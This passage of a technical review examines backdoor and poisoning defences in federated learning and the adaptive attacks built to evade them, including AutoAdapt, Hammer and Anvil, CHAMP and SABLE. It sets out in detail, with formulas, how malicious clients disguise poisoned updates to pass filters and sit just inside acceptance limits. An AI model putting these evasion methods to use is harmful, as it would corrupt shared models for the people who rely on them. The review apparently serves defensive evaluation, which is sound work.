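These shares are rough. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues give standard deviations of 3.1 points for FedMID and 3.5 for plain averaging under the ordinary attack, and none for the adaptive attack. The deviations measure how much accuracy varied over the last ten epochs, so the ten-epoch averages are less variable. If the ten values were independent, and accuracy varied about as much in the adaptive run, each average would have a standard error of about one point, and the 61% share lost on CIFAR-10 would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because each epoch continues from the model before it and so the values aren't independent.

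The drop is probably not noise. The paper includes eight runs of FedMID on CIFAR-10 with either no attack or the ordinary untargeted attack, in which Han and colleagues varied the proportion of attackers and the number of probes. Average accuracy in these runs ranged from 73.7% to 75.2%, and accuracy under the adaptive attack was more than three percentage points below the lowest. The eight runs may all have used the same random division of the data, so a repeat with a different division would show whether the drop is noise.

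On TinyImageNet, the drop of 2.3 points is also larger than FedMID's usual fluctuation of 0.9 points. But plain averaging fluctuated by 4.8 points, more than the whole gain of 3.7 points, so the 62% figure is very unreliable.

Among the twelve methods in the paper, including plain averaging, FedMID had the second-highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ordinary untargeted attack. Its accuracy under the adaptive attack, 70.5%, would have ranked seventh. This comparison puts FedMID at a disadvantage, because nobody had adapted the attack to the other eleven methods, but it shows roughly how large the drop was.

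### The missing undefended control

The 67.8% in this calculation comes from the ordinary attack. Han and colleagues don't report what the adaptive attack does to plain averaging, and the penalty may well weaken the attack, since it restrains the malicious model. FedMID kept 2.7 points of its benefit if plain averaging would still be at 67.8% under the adaptive attack, but contributed nothing if that figure would rise to 70.5%.

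In the same paper, Han and colleagues also tested FedMID against an untargeted version of LIE, apparently on CIFAR-10. FedMID reached 71.4%, while plain averaging, which the paper does include for this attack, reached 71.6%. FedMID did no better than having no defence, because LIE did little damage for a defence to prevent. Without the plain-averaging control, FedMID would seem to have resisted LIE fairly well, since it reached 74.8% under the simpler attack.

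LIE was designed for other defences, yet it left FedMID's accuracy within a point of where the adaptive attack built for FedMID left it. Either FedMID is hard to damage with any untargeted attack, or this version of the adaptive attack is far from the best one available.

### Why the backdoor figures are hard to read

Even a model with no backdoor usually has an ASR above zero, because it still assigns some triggered images to the target class. If the experimenters count images that already belong to that class, the minimum ASR is roughly the class's share of the test set. Han and colleagues don't mention excluding such images, and their results suggest that they counted them. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so the minimum would be near 10%, and no defence in any of their CIFAR-10 experiments reduced ASR below 10%. The lowest values on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are around 0.6%, which is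 also about what a clean model would give with 100 or 200 classes.

On CIFAR-10, the rate therefore rose from about 2 points above the floor (11.8%) to about 4 points above it (13.6%), so the backdoor's effect may have doubled but was still tiny.

On SVHN, the ASR was about 21% with FedMID under either attack and 22.0% with plain averaging under the ordinary attack. About a fifth of the test images are 1s, the most common digit, so the floor would be close to these figures if the target class was 1. The ordinary backdoor hardly worked on SVHN even without a defence, so this result provides no evidence that FedMID can stop a backdoor.

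On CIFAR-100, the ordinary attack had a mean ASR of 48.1% under plain averaging, with a standard deviation of 48.1 points. Because ASR must lie between 0% and 100%, a spread that large means it was near zero in about half of the last epochs and near 100% in the others. The backdoor seems to have come and gone, perhaps depending on which clients the server had just picked. The contrast between defences was clearest on TinyImageNet, where the ordinary attack's ASR was 96.1% under plain averaging and 0.6% under FedMID. FedMID clearly stopped the ordinary backdoor on this dataset. The ASR was also 0.6% when the attackers added the penalty, but it is less clear why this adaptive attack failed. FedMID may have detected the malicious models despite the attempt to disguise them, or the penalty may have kept those models from learning the backdoor properly.

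On TinyImageNet, the adaptive backdoor attack reduced FedMID's accuracy on clean images from 36.1% to 33.2%. Plain averaging had 38.8% under the ordinary backdoor attack, so FedMID already lost some accuracy by removing the backdoor, and it lost about twice as much against the adaptive attackers.

The attackers in this test were also weaker than they needed to be. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested a new defence in a similar set-up: ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 20 clients with 20% malicious, 100 rounds and equally uneven data. Its backdoor also used a small patch in the corner of the image, but reached an ASR of 99.8% under plain averaging, compared with 50.9% in Han and colleagues' experiment. The global model was 90% accurate instead of 69%. Several settings differed. In *FedSurrogate*, all 20 clients took part in every round, honest clients made two passes through their data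 and malicious ones made five. A real attacker could also make more than one pass. A feature-matching attack built on the stronger backdoor would have been a more demanding test of FedMID.

### Whether the filter caught the attackers

Han and colleagues don't report how much weight FedMID gave the malicious clients, which would make the two explanations for a failed backdoor easier to tell apart. A low ASR doesn't prove that a filter is working. Abacha and colleagues report both ASR and detection rates for eight defences. In one of their attacks, each malicious client plants a separate fragment of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack's ASR was 46.4% under plain averaging and 1.0% under AlignIns, a defence that compares the directions and signs of clients' updates. Yet AlignIns flagged only 35% of the malicious clients and 42% of the honest ones, so it was slightly worse at picking out attackers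 than random selection.

The FLARE test includes both checks that the FedMID test lacks. Wang and colleagues first ran their adaptive backdoor attack with no defence, and the global model came to assign the attacker's label with a confidence above 0.9. With FLARE, confidence stayed below 0.1 and the ASR was zero. So the attack worked without a defence, even with its feature-matching term, and FLARE stopped it.

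Wang and colleagues also recorded whether FLARE gave the malicious client a below-average trust score in each round. It did so in every round except the 3rd and the 18th. The attack caused no misclassification in those two rounds either, and they infer that the malicious model had become innocuous. They take this as confirmation that an attacker will find it hard to evade FLARE and do harm at the same time.

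Two rounds are weak evidence for that. With ten clients, the average trust score is 0.1, which is also each client's weight under plain averaging when they all have equal amounts of data. Under plain averaging, the attacker has that weight in every round and can build up the backdoor gradually. Here it had only two chances, 15 rounds apart, and FLARE suppressed its contributions in between. A harmful model might easily have failed to take over the global model in a single round. Testing the malicious model by itself, before aggregation, would have shown whether it still contained the backdoor.

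Rieger and colleagues did measure this for CrowdGuard, and report that the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images in the attackers' own models. CrowdGuard rejected every one of those models and accepted every honest one, even though nine of the 20 clients were malicious in the default set-up. The attack's ASR was 0% under CrowdGuard, compared with 80% under BaFFLe, an older defence in which clients vote on the combined model instead of examining each contribution. Of the three groups, Rieger and colleagues therefore give the most complete evidence that their filter detected working attacks, although those attacks mostly didn't use feature matching.

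### How hard the attackers tried

Rieger and colleagues considered two ways an attacker could adapt to CrowdGuard. The first adds a penalty that keeps the malicious model's weights close to the global model's. The second is feature matching. The attacker trains an honest model on its own data as a reference, records that model's hidden-layer outputs, and then trains the malicious model to imitate them. They found that the weight penalty made malicious models harder to identify, as measured by the significance levels of CrowdGuard's statistical tests, and used it as the default attack in their other experiments.

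Their detection rates across different penalty strengths therefore apply to the penalty on weights. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.9, and detection was perfect throughout. If α has the same meaning as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' constrain-and-scale, the penalty weight λ ranged widely, from 9 down to 0.11. But the attackers' own backdoors apparently still worked perfectly across that range, so the penalty seems to start weakening the backdoor only beyond the values they list. An attacker willing to accept a backdoor that works 60% of the time might have found a better trade-off between evading detection and keeping the backdoor effective there.

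Feature matching hid the attack less well than staying close to the global model's weights, which is a little surprising because the defence inspects features. The default data may explain this. Rieger and colleagues gave different clients different main classes, to make the clients' data as disjoint as possible. An attacker whose images are mostly trucks, for example, can match features on those images but cannot control how its model handles a validating client's images of birds. Staying close to the global model's weights limits the changes on every kind of image. With IID data, the ranking of the two methods could be reversed.

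FLARE's attacker had better information. Wang and colleagues started from Bhagoji and colleagues' loss, with its penalty on the distance between updates, and added a term $\eta\, d_{\text{plr}}$, where

$$d_{\text{plr}} = \sum_{i=1}^{c} \bigl\lVert \bar r_i^{\,\text{mal}} - \bar r_i^{\,\text{ben}} \bigr\rVert .$$

Here $\bar r_i^{\,\text{mal}}$ is the malicious model's average penultimate-layer output over the attacker's training images of class $i$, and $\bar r_i^{\,\text{ben}}$ is the same average for a model with the average honest update. (The printed formula has no norm bars, but without them the sum would be a vector and couldn't be added to a loss.) Wang and colleagues' attacker uses real images and the layer that FLARE inspects. Its reference is honest clients, whereas FedMID's attacker uses the global model.

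The test's weakness is that the attacker matches only the average features for each class, while FLARE uses MMD to compare whole distributions, which can differ even when their averages agree. Suppose that, for one class, a single activation is normally distributed around the same mean in all models, but with a standard deviation of 1 in honest models and 3 in the malicious one. The attacker's penalty is zero because the averages agree. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, however, the MMD between the two distributions is $0.577 + 0.229 - 0.603 \approx 0.20$, compared with zero for identical distributions. The attacker could therefore satisfy its own penalty completely and still have features that are unusual by FLARE's measure. The test shows that FLARE resists an attacker who matches class averages, which is a weaker attack than matching the full distributions.

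The paper's description of the test also gives no value for $\eta$ and no results for different values. The test covers only a backdoor attack, and the paper's default for backdoors is one malicious client in ten, which leaves out the case where several feature-matching attackers vote for one another. The journal version repeats the same test with the same results. Its new experiments include one on census records, but with the ordinary attack.

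FedMID gave its attackers the least room to adjust, using λ = 1 on every dataset. The best value probably varies between datasets, because the penalty is added to a classification loss whose size also varies. A model that gives every class the same probability, for example, has a classification loss of $\ln 10 = 2.3$ on CIFAR-10 and $\ln 200 = 5.3$ on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, where the adaptive attack achieved nothing, the penalty may have been so strong that it suppressed the attack or so weak that FedMID still recognised it. Trying two or three other values of λ would have helped to separate these possibilities. The 70.5% on CIFAR-10 comes from a single untuned attempt, and a tuned attack could only do as well or better.

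### Feature matching against a defence for merged models

Evidence from outside federated learning shows that hiding a backdoor among normal features can defeat some defences. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies model merging, in which a developer takes several copies of one pre-trained model, each fine-tuned for a different task, and combines their weights into a single model. As in federated learning, one malicious contributor can plant a backdoor in the result. The paper's defence, LFPM, trains an additional model to counteract backdoors and merges it with the rest, without trying to identify the malicious contributor.

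To test LFPM, Zhu and colleagues designed an attack that makes the model's features for triggered images resemble its features for clean images from the target class. The attacker also trains the model to keep predicting the target class for features partway between clean and triggered ones, because LFPM works along that path. The attack on FedMID instead makes two models respond alike to the same clean inputs.

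They merged models for six image tasks and ran both the ordinary and the adaptive attack against an undefended merged model and five defences. The ASR on the task under attack was:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.96% |
| IBVS | 64.2% | 80.1% |
| SAU | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| SAM | 10.0% | 32.3% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 18.1% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 2.4% |

On the undefended model, the disguise did not make the attack less successful. LFPM kept the ASR low, though it was nearly five times as high as before. The other four defences did worse, even though Zhu and colleagues had designed the attack with LFPM in mind. SAM and PAM, which train the model to be less sensitive to small changes in its weights, had looked fairly effective against the ordinary backdoor, but the adaptive attack raised their ASR three- to fourfold.

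## Attacks that optimise against the defence's own score

The attackers in FedMID's test pulled their models towards the global model with a fixed weight, whether or not FedMID would already have accepted them. An attacker who can compute the defence's score could instead look for the most harmful model whose score is still acceptable. Several groups have published attacks of this kind since 2024. Nearly all of these attacks disguise the model's parameters, because most defences inspect parameters.

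### AutoAdapt: ranges instead of a fixed weight

In *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Krauß, König and colleagues (2024) examined how researchers had tested defences that filter out malicious models, and found no agreed definition of an adaptive attacker. Some papers didn't test against one. Those that did most often used constrain-and-scale, which sets a fixed balance between attack and disguise.

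Under a more demanding definition, the adversary controls a minority of the clients and knows the server's code, including the details of its defence. It tries to make the backdoor work as well as possible while keeping every quantity that the defence measures within the range that honest models produce.

A fixed penalty weight works poorly here. The attacker has to find the weight by trial and error, and may never find a good one. The penalty continues to constrain the model even after it looks normal, which weakens the attack for no benefit. If the defence measures several quantities and the attacker simply adds up their penalties, those with large numerical values dominate the total.

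Krauß and colleagues' method, AutoAdapt, gets the ranges from the attacker's own clients. These clients first train on clean data, and the lowest and highest values they produce for each measurement become its limits. The lower limit helps against a server that rejects models for changing too little. The clients then train on poisoned data, at first without the limits and later with them.

Each limit becomes a constraint of the form $h_j(w) \le 0$, where $w$ stands for the malicious model's parameters. AutoAdapt uses a standard technique for constrained problems, the augmented Lagrangian, and minimises

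$$f(w) + \frac{1}{2c}\sum_j \Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; \mu_j + c\,h_j(w)\bigr)^2 - \mu_j^2\Bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the attack's own loss, $c$ is a constant, and $\mu_j$ is a multiplier for constraint $j$. If the model breaks the constraint, AutoAdapt adds $c\,h_j(w)$ to $\mu_j$. Once the model satisfies the constraint, $\mu_j$ returns to zero. In effect, each constraint has its own λ.

In the linear example from earlier, the attack's loss is $(a-3)^2$, and the average distance from the global model's features is $0.80a$. Suppose honest models are at most 0.80 from the global model, so $h(a) = 0.80a - 0.80$. With a multiplier of zero and $c = 3.125$, chosen to keep the numbers simple, the best $a$ is 2. That breaks the constraint, so the multiplier rises to 2.5 and the best $a$ falls to 1.5. After the next update, the multiplier is 3.75 and the best $a$ is 1.25, and they eventually approach 5 and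 1. A fixed penalty with λ = 5 also gives $a = 1$, but the attacker would have to guess that λ. If honest models were up to 1.60 from the global model, AutoAdapt would converge to $a = 2$, while the fixed penalty would still give $a = 1$.

Krauß and colleagues tested AutoAdapt on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, IID data and 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The backdoor made the model label green cars as birds. In the hardest test, they set upper and lower limits on both the cosine and the Euclidean distance to the global model in each of seven layers, for a total of 28 constraints. AutoAdapt met 26 of them fully and missed the other two by a negligible amount. Across the experiments, the backdoor worked on 80% to 100% of triggered inputs in the malicious models and on all of them in the aggregated model. Constrain-and-scale could disguise the whole model or a single layer after a search over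 nine weights, but when it had to disguise every layer separately, at least one layer stayed outside its range.

The paper's headline figure is a 15-fold speed-up in testing with AutoAdapt. This figure compares nine runs, each with a different fixed weight, to one AutoAdapt run in which the constraints are active for a single epoch. The test with 28 constraints needed two to four such epochs, and the speed-up with three epochs is 11-fold.

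AutoAdapt also got past four defences, including Krum and MultiKrum, both of which selected only poisoned models. Krum's proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires $2f + 2 < n$, and with nine attackers among 20 clients both sides equal 20.

All these constraints concern parameters. AutoAdapt can handle other measurements if the attacker can write them as a loss function, though Krauß and colleagues admit that writing one can be very hard. FedMID's distances and FLARE's MMD already have explicit formulas, so they seem suitable, but their paper doesn't test either.

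The disguised models also tended to cluster at the edge of the permitted range. A defence that checks how models are spread within the range, as well as its limits, might detect nine of them in nearly the same place. Krauß and colleagues reply that the attacker can give its clients slightly different ranges.

### An adversary who sees every honest update

AutoAdapt uses the attacker's own data to estimate what honest models look like. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes a full-information adversary that knows the aggregation rule and its parameters. In every round, this adversary sees all the honest updates before it sends its own, so it doesn't need to estimate them. Its clients can also coordinate.

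This threat model closely resembles the one Blanchard and colleagues used in their 2017 proof about Krum, although Fenaux and colleagues present it as new. A real client normally can't see other clients' updates, so a successful attack shows that a defence fails in the worst case, but doesn't show how well it would work against an ordinary malicious client.

An attacker who sees the honest updates can avoid a weakness of imitating the global model. In the geometric picture used earlier, an attacker who starts from the global model stands out once the honest clients' shared movement $S$ exceeds 1. Starting from the average of the honest updates avoids this, because the average already contains the shared movement. With $N$ honest clients, the average is $\sqrt{1 - 1/N}$ from each honest update, and the honest updates are $\sqrt 2$ from one another. The attacker can therefore move $\sqrt{1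 + 1/N}$, slightly more than one unit, in its own direction before it looks less normal than the honest updates do, however large $S$ is.

### Large and small deviations

The paper's theory sorts attacks by how far malicious updates lie from honest ones on average:

$$\delta = \bigl\lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}] \bigr\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average update of each group. Robust aggregation and outlier detection stop attacks with a large δ. Fenaux and colleagues call these defences the anvil. The hammer consists of removal defences, which don't try to identify attackers. They change the aggregated model slightly, for example by training it further on clean data, and this erases a weak backdoor. A strong backdoor survives unless the server changes the model so much that it also loses accuracy on ordinary inputs.

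Suppose an outlier detector stops every attack with δ above 5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below 3. Either defence alone leaves the attacker a wide range of δ, but together they leave only the range from 3 to 5. If fine-tuning worked up to 6, the two defences would overlap and leave no usable δ. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences do overlap in this way.

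FedMID, FLARE and CrowdGuard are all anvil defences, so the theory predicts that a well-informed attacker can beat each of them. But the theory rests on intuitive arguments about a single number, δ, which is a distance between parameters. A defence that measures responses could treat two attacks with the same δ very differently, so it may have no single threshold for δ.

### Scaling, interpolation and optimisation

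Fenaux and colleagues use three strategies, depending on how the defence works.

Scaling works against rules that limit the influence of each update. Norm bounding, for example, shortens any update longer than a threshold $\eta$, so the attacker scales the malicious update to exactly that length. Median-of-means puts the clients into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. A very large malicious update dominates its group's average and shifts the median slightly in every parameter, and these shifts add up. Scaling also helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning, since a more deeply embedded backdoor is harder to remove without lowering accuracy.

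Interpolation works against rules that accept or reject whole updates. The attacker starts with the model it would like to send, $w_m$, and mixes in the honest average, $w_b$:

$$w_m' = \alpha\, w_m + (1-\alpha)\, w_b .$$

The attacker simulates the defence to find the largest α that the server will still accept. In the example with five clients, the honest values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, which average 1.0, and the attacker wants to send −9. The lowest value that Krum will select is just above 0.8, so α must stay just below 0.02. The attacker has little room here because there is only one parameter. In a large network, honest updates differ in many directions and leave the space near their average almost empty, as in the geometric picture. An update placed there can carry a backdoor, and Krum then uses that update without averaging it with the others.

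*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that repeatedly perturbs a poisoned gradient to fit the boundary of what a defence accepts.

Optimisation puts the defence's score into the attacker's training loss. Multi-Metrics, one of the targets, scores each client by three kinds of distance to the other clients and averages the 30% with the lowest scores. The score, $M$, is differentiable, so the attacker can minimise

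$$\lambda L_{\text{adv}} + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{malicious}} M - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{honest}} M .$$

This differs from the feature-matching penalty in two ways. It has no reference model, because the attacker lowers the score directly instead of imitating a model that should score well. Its last term also rewards the attacker for making honest clients look worse, which is possible because every client's score depends on all the others. FedMID's scores are also relative, and in the earlier example two mimics caused five honest clients to lose their weight, but Han and colleagues' penalty has no term that rewards this effect.

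An attacker who can't differentiate the defence's score can optimise a differentiable substitute. FLAME groups clients by the angles between their models, shortens long updates to the median length, and adds noise. The attack on FLAME rewards a small angle between the malicious model and the honest models that FLAME accepts. It also penalises updates shorter than a target length, which keeps the malicious update large enough to survive the noise. A penalty on distance from the global model would shrink the update instead.

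### Results against existing defences

Fenaux and colleagues ran these attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 20 clients. For each defence, they looked for the smallest number of malicious clients that could break it. They seem to count a defence as broken when the ASR is above 50%.

| Defence | Fewest malicious clients | ASR with that number | ASR with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
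| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5% | 98.7% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

Krum gave almost no protection compared with the undefended control in the first row. Two malicious clients barely broke FLAME, but eight defeated it almost completely. In the runs with the fewest attackers, accuracy on clean images was 76% to 88%, compared with 83% for the undefended model, so the attacks didn't succeed by ruining the model's general accuracy.

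Fenaux and colleagues describe attacks on 13 defences but tested attacks on only seven. The table includes six of these, and the seventh is a repeated version of median-of-means that gave nearly the same results. Two of the six untested defences combine several methods, and Fenaux and colleagues argue that breaking one component is enough to defeat them. They expect the other four (MARS, MASA, BART-FL and AlignIns) to fail because these defences rely on principles similar to those of Krum and Multi-Metrics.

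That is a weak reason to count them as broken, because Tramèr and colleagues had to tune each attack to the defence it targeted. MASA is also quite different from Krum. It makes each client's model unlearn the main task on clean data and looks for models whose loss rises unusually fast. It is perhaps the closest of the 13 to a defence that compares intermediate outputs, since it tests how models behave on data.

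The 13 do not include FedMID, FLARE or CrowdGuard. Against FedMID, an attacker who could see honest updates could compute the honest clients' features directly instead of using the global model as a stand-in. Against CrowdGuard, the attacker would have excellent reference models but still wouldn't know which images the validating clients use to test models.

### Combining filtering with removal

Fenaux and colleagues respond to their own attacks by pairing each filter with fine-tuning. After aggregation, the server trains the global model on 2,000 clean examples, with a learning rate that starts high and a limit on the size of each gradient. They found that without this limit, the high learning rate often destroyed the model.

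Three combinations stayed unbroken with as many as eight malicious clients out of 20. The table shows their ASR.

| Filter paired with fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.7% | 12.6% | 21.8% |
| Krum | 26.9% | 19.9% | 11.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.5% | 37.9% | 37.1% |

This is a large improvement, since Krum alone and fine-tuning alone each failed against one attacker. Not every pairing worked. Fine-tuning with norm bounding failed at four malicious clients, and fine-tuning with median-of-means failed at two, the same number as median-of-means alone. The server therefore has to find a filter and a removal method whose ranges overlap.

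Whether a defence counts as "unbroken" also depends on the 50% threshold. Against four older attacks, the same three combinations mostly kept the ASR between 3% and 4% on CIFAR-10, which is probably close to the rate for a clean model. An ASR of 35.5% is about ten times as high, and a backdoor that works about a third of the time would still be useful to many attackers. With eight attackers, the defence also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 84.6% for the undefended model to between 74.9% and 79.6% for the three combinations.

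The attacks themselves raise a more serious doubt. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter combined with fine-tuning, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest δ that the filter will accept. The paper therefore describes no attack built for a combination. But one backdoor could survive fine-tuning better than another with the same δ. An attacker who knows that the server will fine-tune could simulate this step during training and choose the more durable backdoor. By the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients*, the attacks adapt to the filter but not to the fine-tuning.

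The combinations also need a server with access to individual updates, a majority of honest clients, and clean data from the same distribution as the clients'. The 2,000 examples are 4% of the training set and slightly fewer than an average client holds, so Fenaux and colleagues describe the server as equivalent to one trusted client. This is still about 200 times as much data as FLARE uses in most of its experiments, while FedMID needs no clean data.

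### Matching the size of the last global step

Full information isn't always necessary. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, designed an attack for a client that doesn't know the defence and can't see other clients' updates. It knows only the global models it has received. From the last two, it computes how far each layer moved in the previous round, and it shrinks its own update in layer $l$ by the factor

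$$s_l = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{global}}^{\,l} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}}^{\,l} \rVert}\right).$$

Although Yang and colleagues call this alignment, it matches only the size of the update and not its direction.

Limiting each layer separately preserves more of the attack than scaling the whole update. Suppose the last global step moved one layer by 0.5 and another by 0.3, and the malicious update moves them by 2.0 and 0.2. Yang and colleagues' rule cuts the first change to 0.5 and leaves the second alone. If the attacker matched only the total length, it would multiply both changes by 0.29. The first layer would still move by 0.58, which is more than 0.5, and the second would move by only 0.06, although its original change of 0.2 was already below 0.3.

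The experiments support this. Each round included ten clients, one of them malicious, and the data were non-IID. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, FLAME accepted the malicious client in 90% of rounds whether the attacker scaled each layer or the whole model, but the ASR was 97.5% when it scaled each layer and 45.8% when it scaled the whole model. Without scaling, FLAME accepted the client in about 1% of rounds and the ASR was 7.1%.

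MultiKrum favoured the attacker, as the geometric picture predicts. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it accepted the malicious client in 68% of rounds and honest clients in 38% on average.

Yang and colleagues also tested their attack against FLARE, a defence based on intermediate outputs. Theirs is the only one of these attacks to have been tested against a defence of that kind. It averaged an ASR of 96% to 98%, but an ordinary backdoor with no disguise averaged 98% or more in the same three settings, so these results don't show whether the alignment helps against FLARE.

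It does raise questions about FLARE, which reduced the ASR to zero in Wang and colleagues' main tests, where one client in ten was also malicious. The non-IID data may partly explain the difference, because unusual honest clients make it harder for FLARE to single out the malicious one. Yang and colleagues' attacker also trained for six epochs per round, while honest clients trained for two. The two groups may also have set up FLARE's auxiliary examples differently.

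### Learning from whether an update got through

The global model gives a client another kind of information. If a backdoor starts to appear in it, the server has probably been accepting the malicious updates. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, use this feedback to set the weight of the disguise. Their attack, CHAMP, minimises

$$L_{\text{pois}} + \alpha_t L_{\text{prox}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \bar v_t .$$

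$L_{\text{pois}}$ trains the backdoor, and $L_{\text{prox}}$ measures the distance from the previous global model. $\bar v_t$ estimates how strongly the global model shows signs of the backdoor, averaged over recent rounds. If this estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the weight on the disguise falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and the attacker concentrates on the backdoor.

The backdoor's success rate on the global model stays near zero until the backdoor has taken hold. To detect progress earlier, McGaughey and colleagues train several small reference models, some with the backdoor and some without, and a classifier that tells their outputs apart. The classifier can pick up a change in the global model's outputs before the model's predictions change. When they used the success rate instead, the attacker was accepted quickly but kept prioritising the disguise.

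The CHAMP experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious, and IID data. The table gives the final ASR on CIFAR-10 for the ordinary backdoor and for CHAMP with two measures of distance to the global model. The Huber loss is a variant of squared distance that gives less weight to large differences.

| Defence | Ordinary backdoor | CHAMP, cosine distance | CHAMP, Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 3.1% | 2.5% | 100% |
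| MultiKrum | 1.4% | 1.5% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0.8% | 3.6% | 82.1% |
| AlignIns | 2.5% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 18.4% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| FoolsGold | 47.0% | 47.5% | 34.0% |

The ordinary backdoor reached 50.6% under plain averaging, so with the Huber loss, a model defended by Krum, MultiKrum or Bulyan was worse off than an undefended model facing the simpler attack. CHAMP gained little against defences where the ordinary backdoor already worked, such as FoolsGold.

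The choice of distance matters as much as the feedback. With cosine distance, CHAMP was useless against Krum. McGaughey and colleagues' main comparison uses whichever of three distances worked best against each defence, but an attacker who didn't know the defence couldn't make that choice. They suggest the Huber loss for such an attacker. The table mostly supports this, though the Huber loss made the attack on FoolsGold weaker than using no disguise. The weight $\alpha_t$ never goes above 1, so the feedback can't compensate for a distance whose values are too small to matter.

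### SABLE: pushing features apart

Most of these attacks use a small patch of pixels as the trigger. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) argue that such patches make defences look better than they are, and use natural-looking triggers instead. In one task, an image-editing model adds sunglasses to photographs of faces, and the backdoor makes a hair-colour classifier label the hair "black". In another, a small blue cap above a stop sign makes a classifier misclassify it as a different sign.

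Their attack, SABLE, has a loss on intermediate outputs that works in the opposite direction to feature matching. For a clean image $x^c$ and the same image with the trigger, $x^t$, it adds

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - \lVert \phi(x^c) - \phi(x^t) \rVert_2^2\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ gives the features at the penultimate layer and $m$ is a margin. The loss pushes the two sets of features apart until their squared distance reaches the margin, which helps the model distinguish the trigger from the rest of the picture. A separate penalty keeps the parameters close to the global model's, and SABLE also reduces changes to the parameters that matter most for clean images.

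SABLE's loss needn't conflict with the feature-matching penalty. The penalty compares two models on the same clean probes, while SABLE's loss compares a clean and a triggered image within one model. A malicious model could match the global model's features on every clean image and still respond very differently when sunglasses, the trigger, are added. A defence that uses only clean probes wouldn't measure that difference directly.

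Herath and colleagues tested SABLE with eight clients, two of them malicious, and compared it with a backdoor that used the same triggers without the extra terms. On the hair-colour task with ResNet-18, SABLE raised the ASR under MultiKrum from 52.1% to 84.5%. Accuracy on clean images was 79.5%, compared with 89.9% for the simpler attack, and this drop might alert a server that monitors accuracy. Under FLAME, the ASR hardly changed, at 59.3% and 59.8%. On the traffic signs, with a different network, the ASR under MultiKrum rose from 63.4% to 98.4%.

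The comparison removes all the extra terms at once, so it doesn't show how much the feature loss contributes. Herath and colleagues did vary the weights separately under the trimmed mean. For both the feature loss and the parameter penalty, the ASR was highest at a moderate weight and fell when the weight was too large.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What it matches | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
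| AutoAdapt, Krauß and colleagues | The defence, and honest models trained on its own data | The honest range of each distance, layer by layer | Fully met 26 of 28 constraints; 100% ASR against Krum with 9 of 20 clients malicious |
| *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues | The defence, its parameters and every honest update | The defence's score, its acceptance boundary or its size limit | Broke all seven defences tested with one to four of 20 clients; three combined defences held |
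| Layer-wise alignment, Yang and colleagues | Successive global models | The size of the last global step in each layer | 97.5% ASR against FLAME (VGG19, CIFAR-10) with one client in ten malicious |
| CHAMP, McGaughey and colleagues | Successive global models | The previous global model, with a weight set by feedback | Raised ASR against Krum from 3.1% to 100% with one of ten clients malicious |
| SABLE, Herath and colleagues | The current global model | The global model's parameters, while separating clean and triggered features | Raised ASR against MultiKrum from 52.1% to 84.5%, with almost no gain against FLAME (ResNet-18, faces) |

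## How to design an adaptive test of a robust training method

An adaptive attack can fail because the defence is sound, the attacker chose the wrong target, or the attacker optimised badly. Of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues got past, one had survived its designers' attack because the attack had the wrong target, and another because the attack was poorly optimised.

The Odds are Odd detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and flagging it if the class scores shift more than usual. Its designers tested it with a badly aimed attack, which altered images to be robust to noise and had little success. Those images made the classifier abnormally confident, which also raises the detector's statistic. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, which is feature matching at the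 last layer. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of these images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

The badly optimised attack was on k-Winners-Take-All, a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Tiny changes to an image make the network's loss jump, so the gradient at any single point is useless to an attacker. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues kept an ordinary classification loss but averaged its gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step of their attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

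In both cases the original result looked like robustness. A good test therefore has to collect evidence that the attack itself was working.

### Which lessons carry over to training

Some of the advice applies here unchanged. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. Designers who adjust the defence after seeing the result therefore need a new attack, just as they would need new test data.

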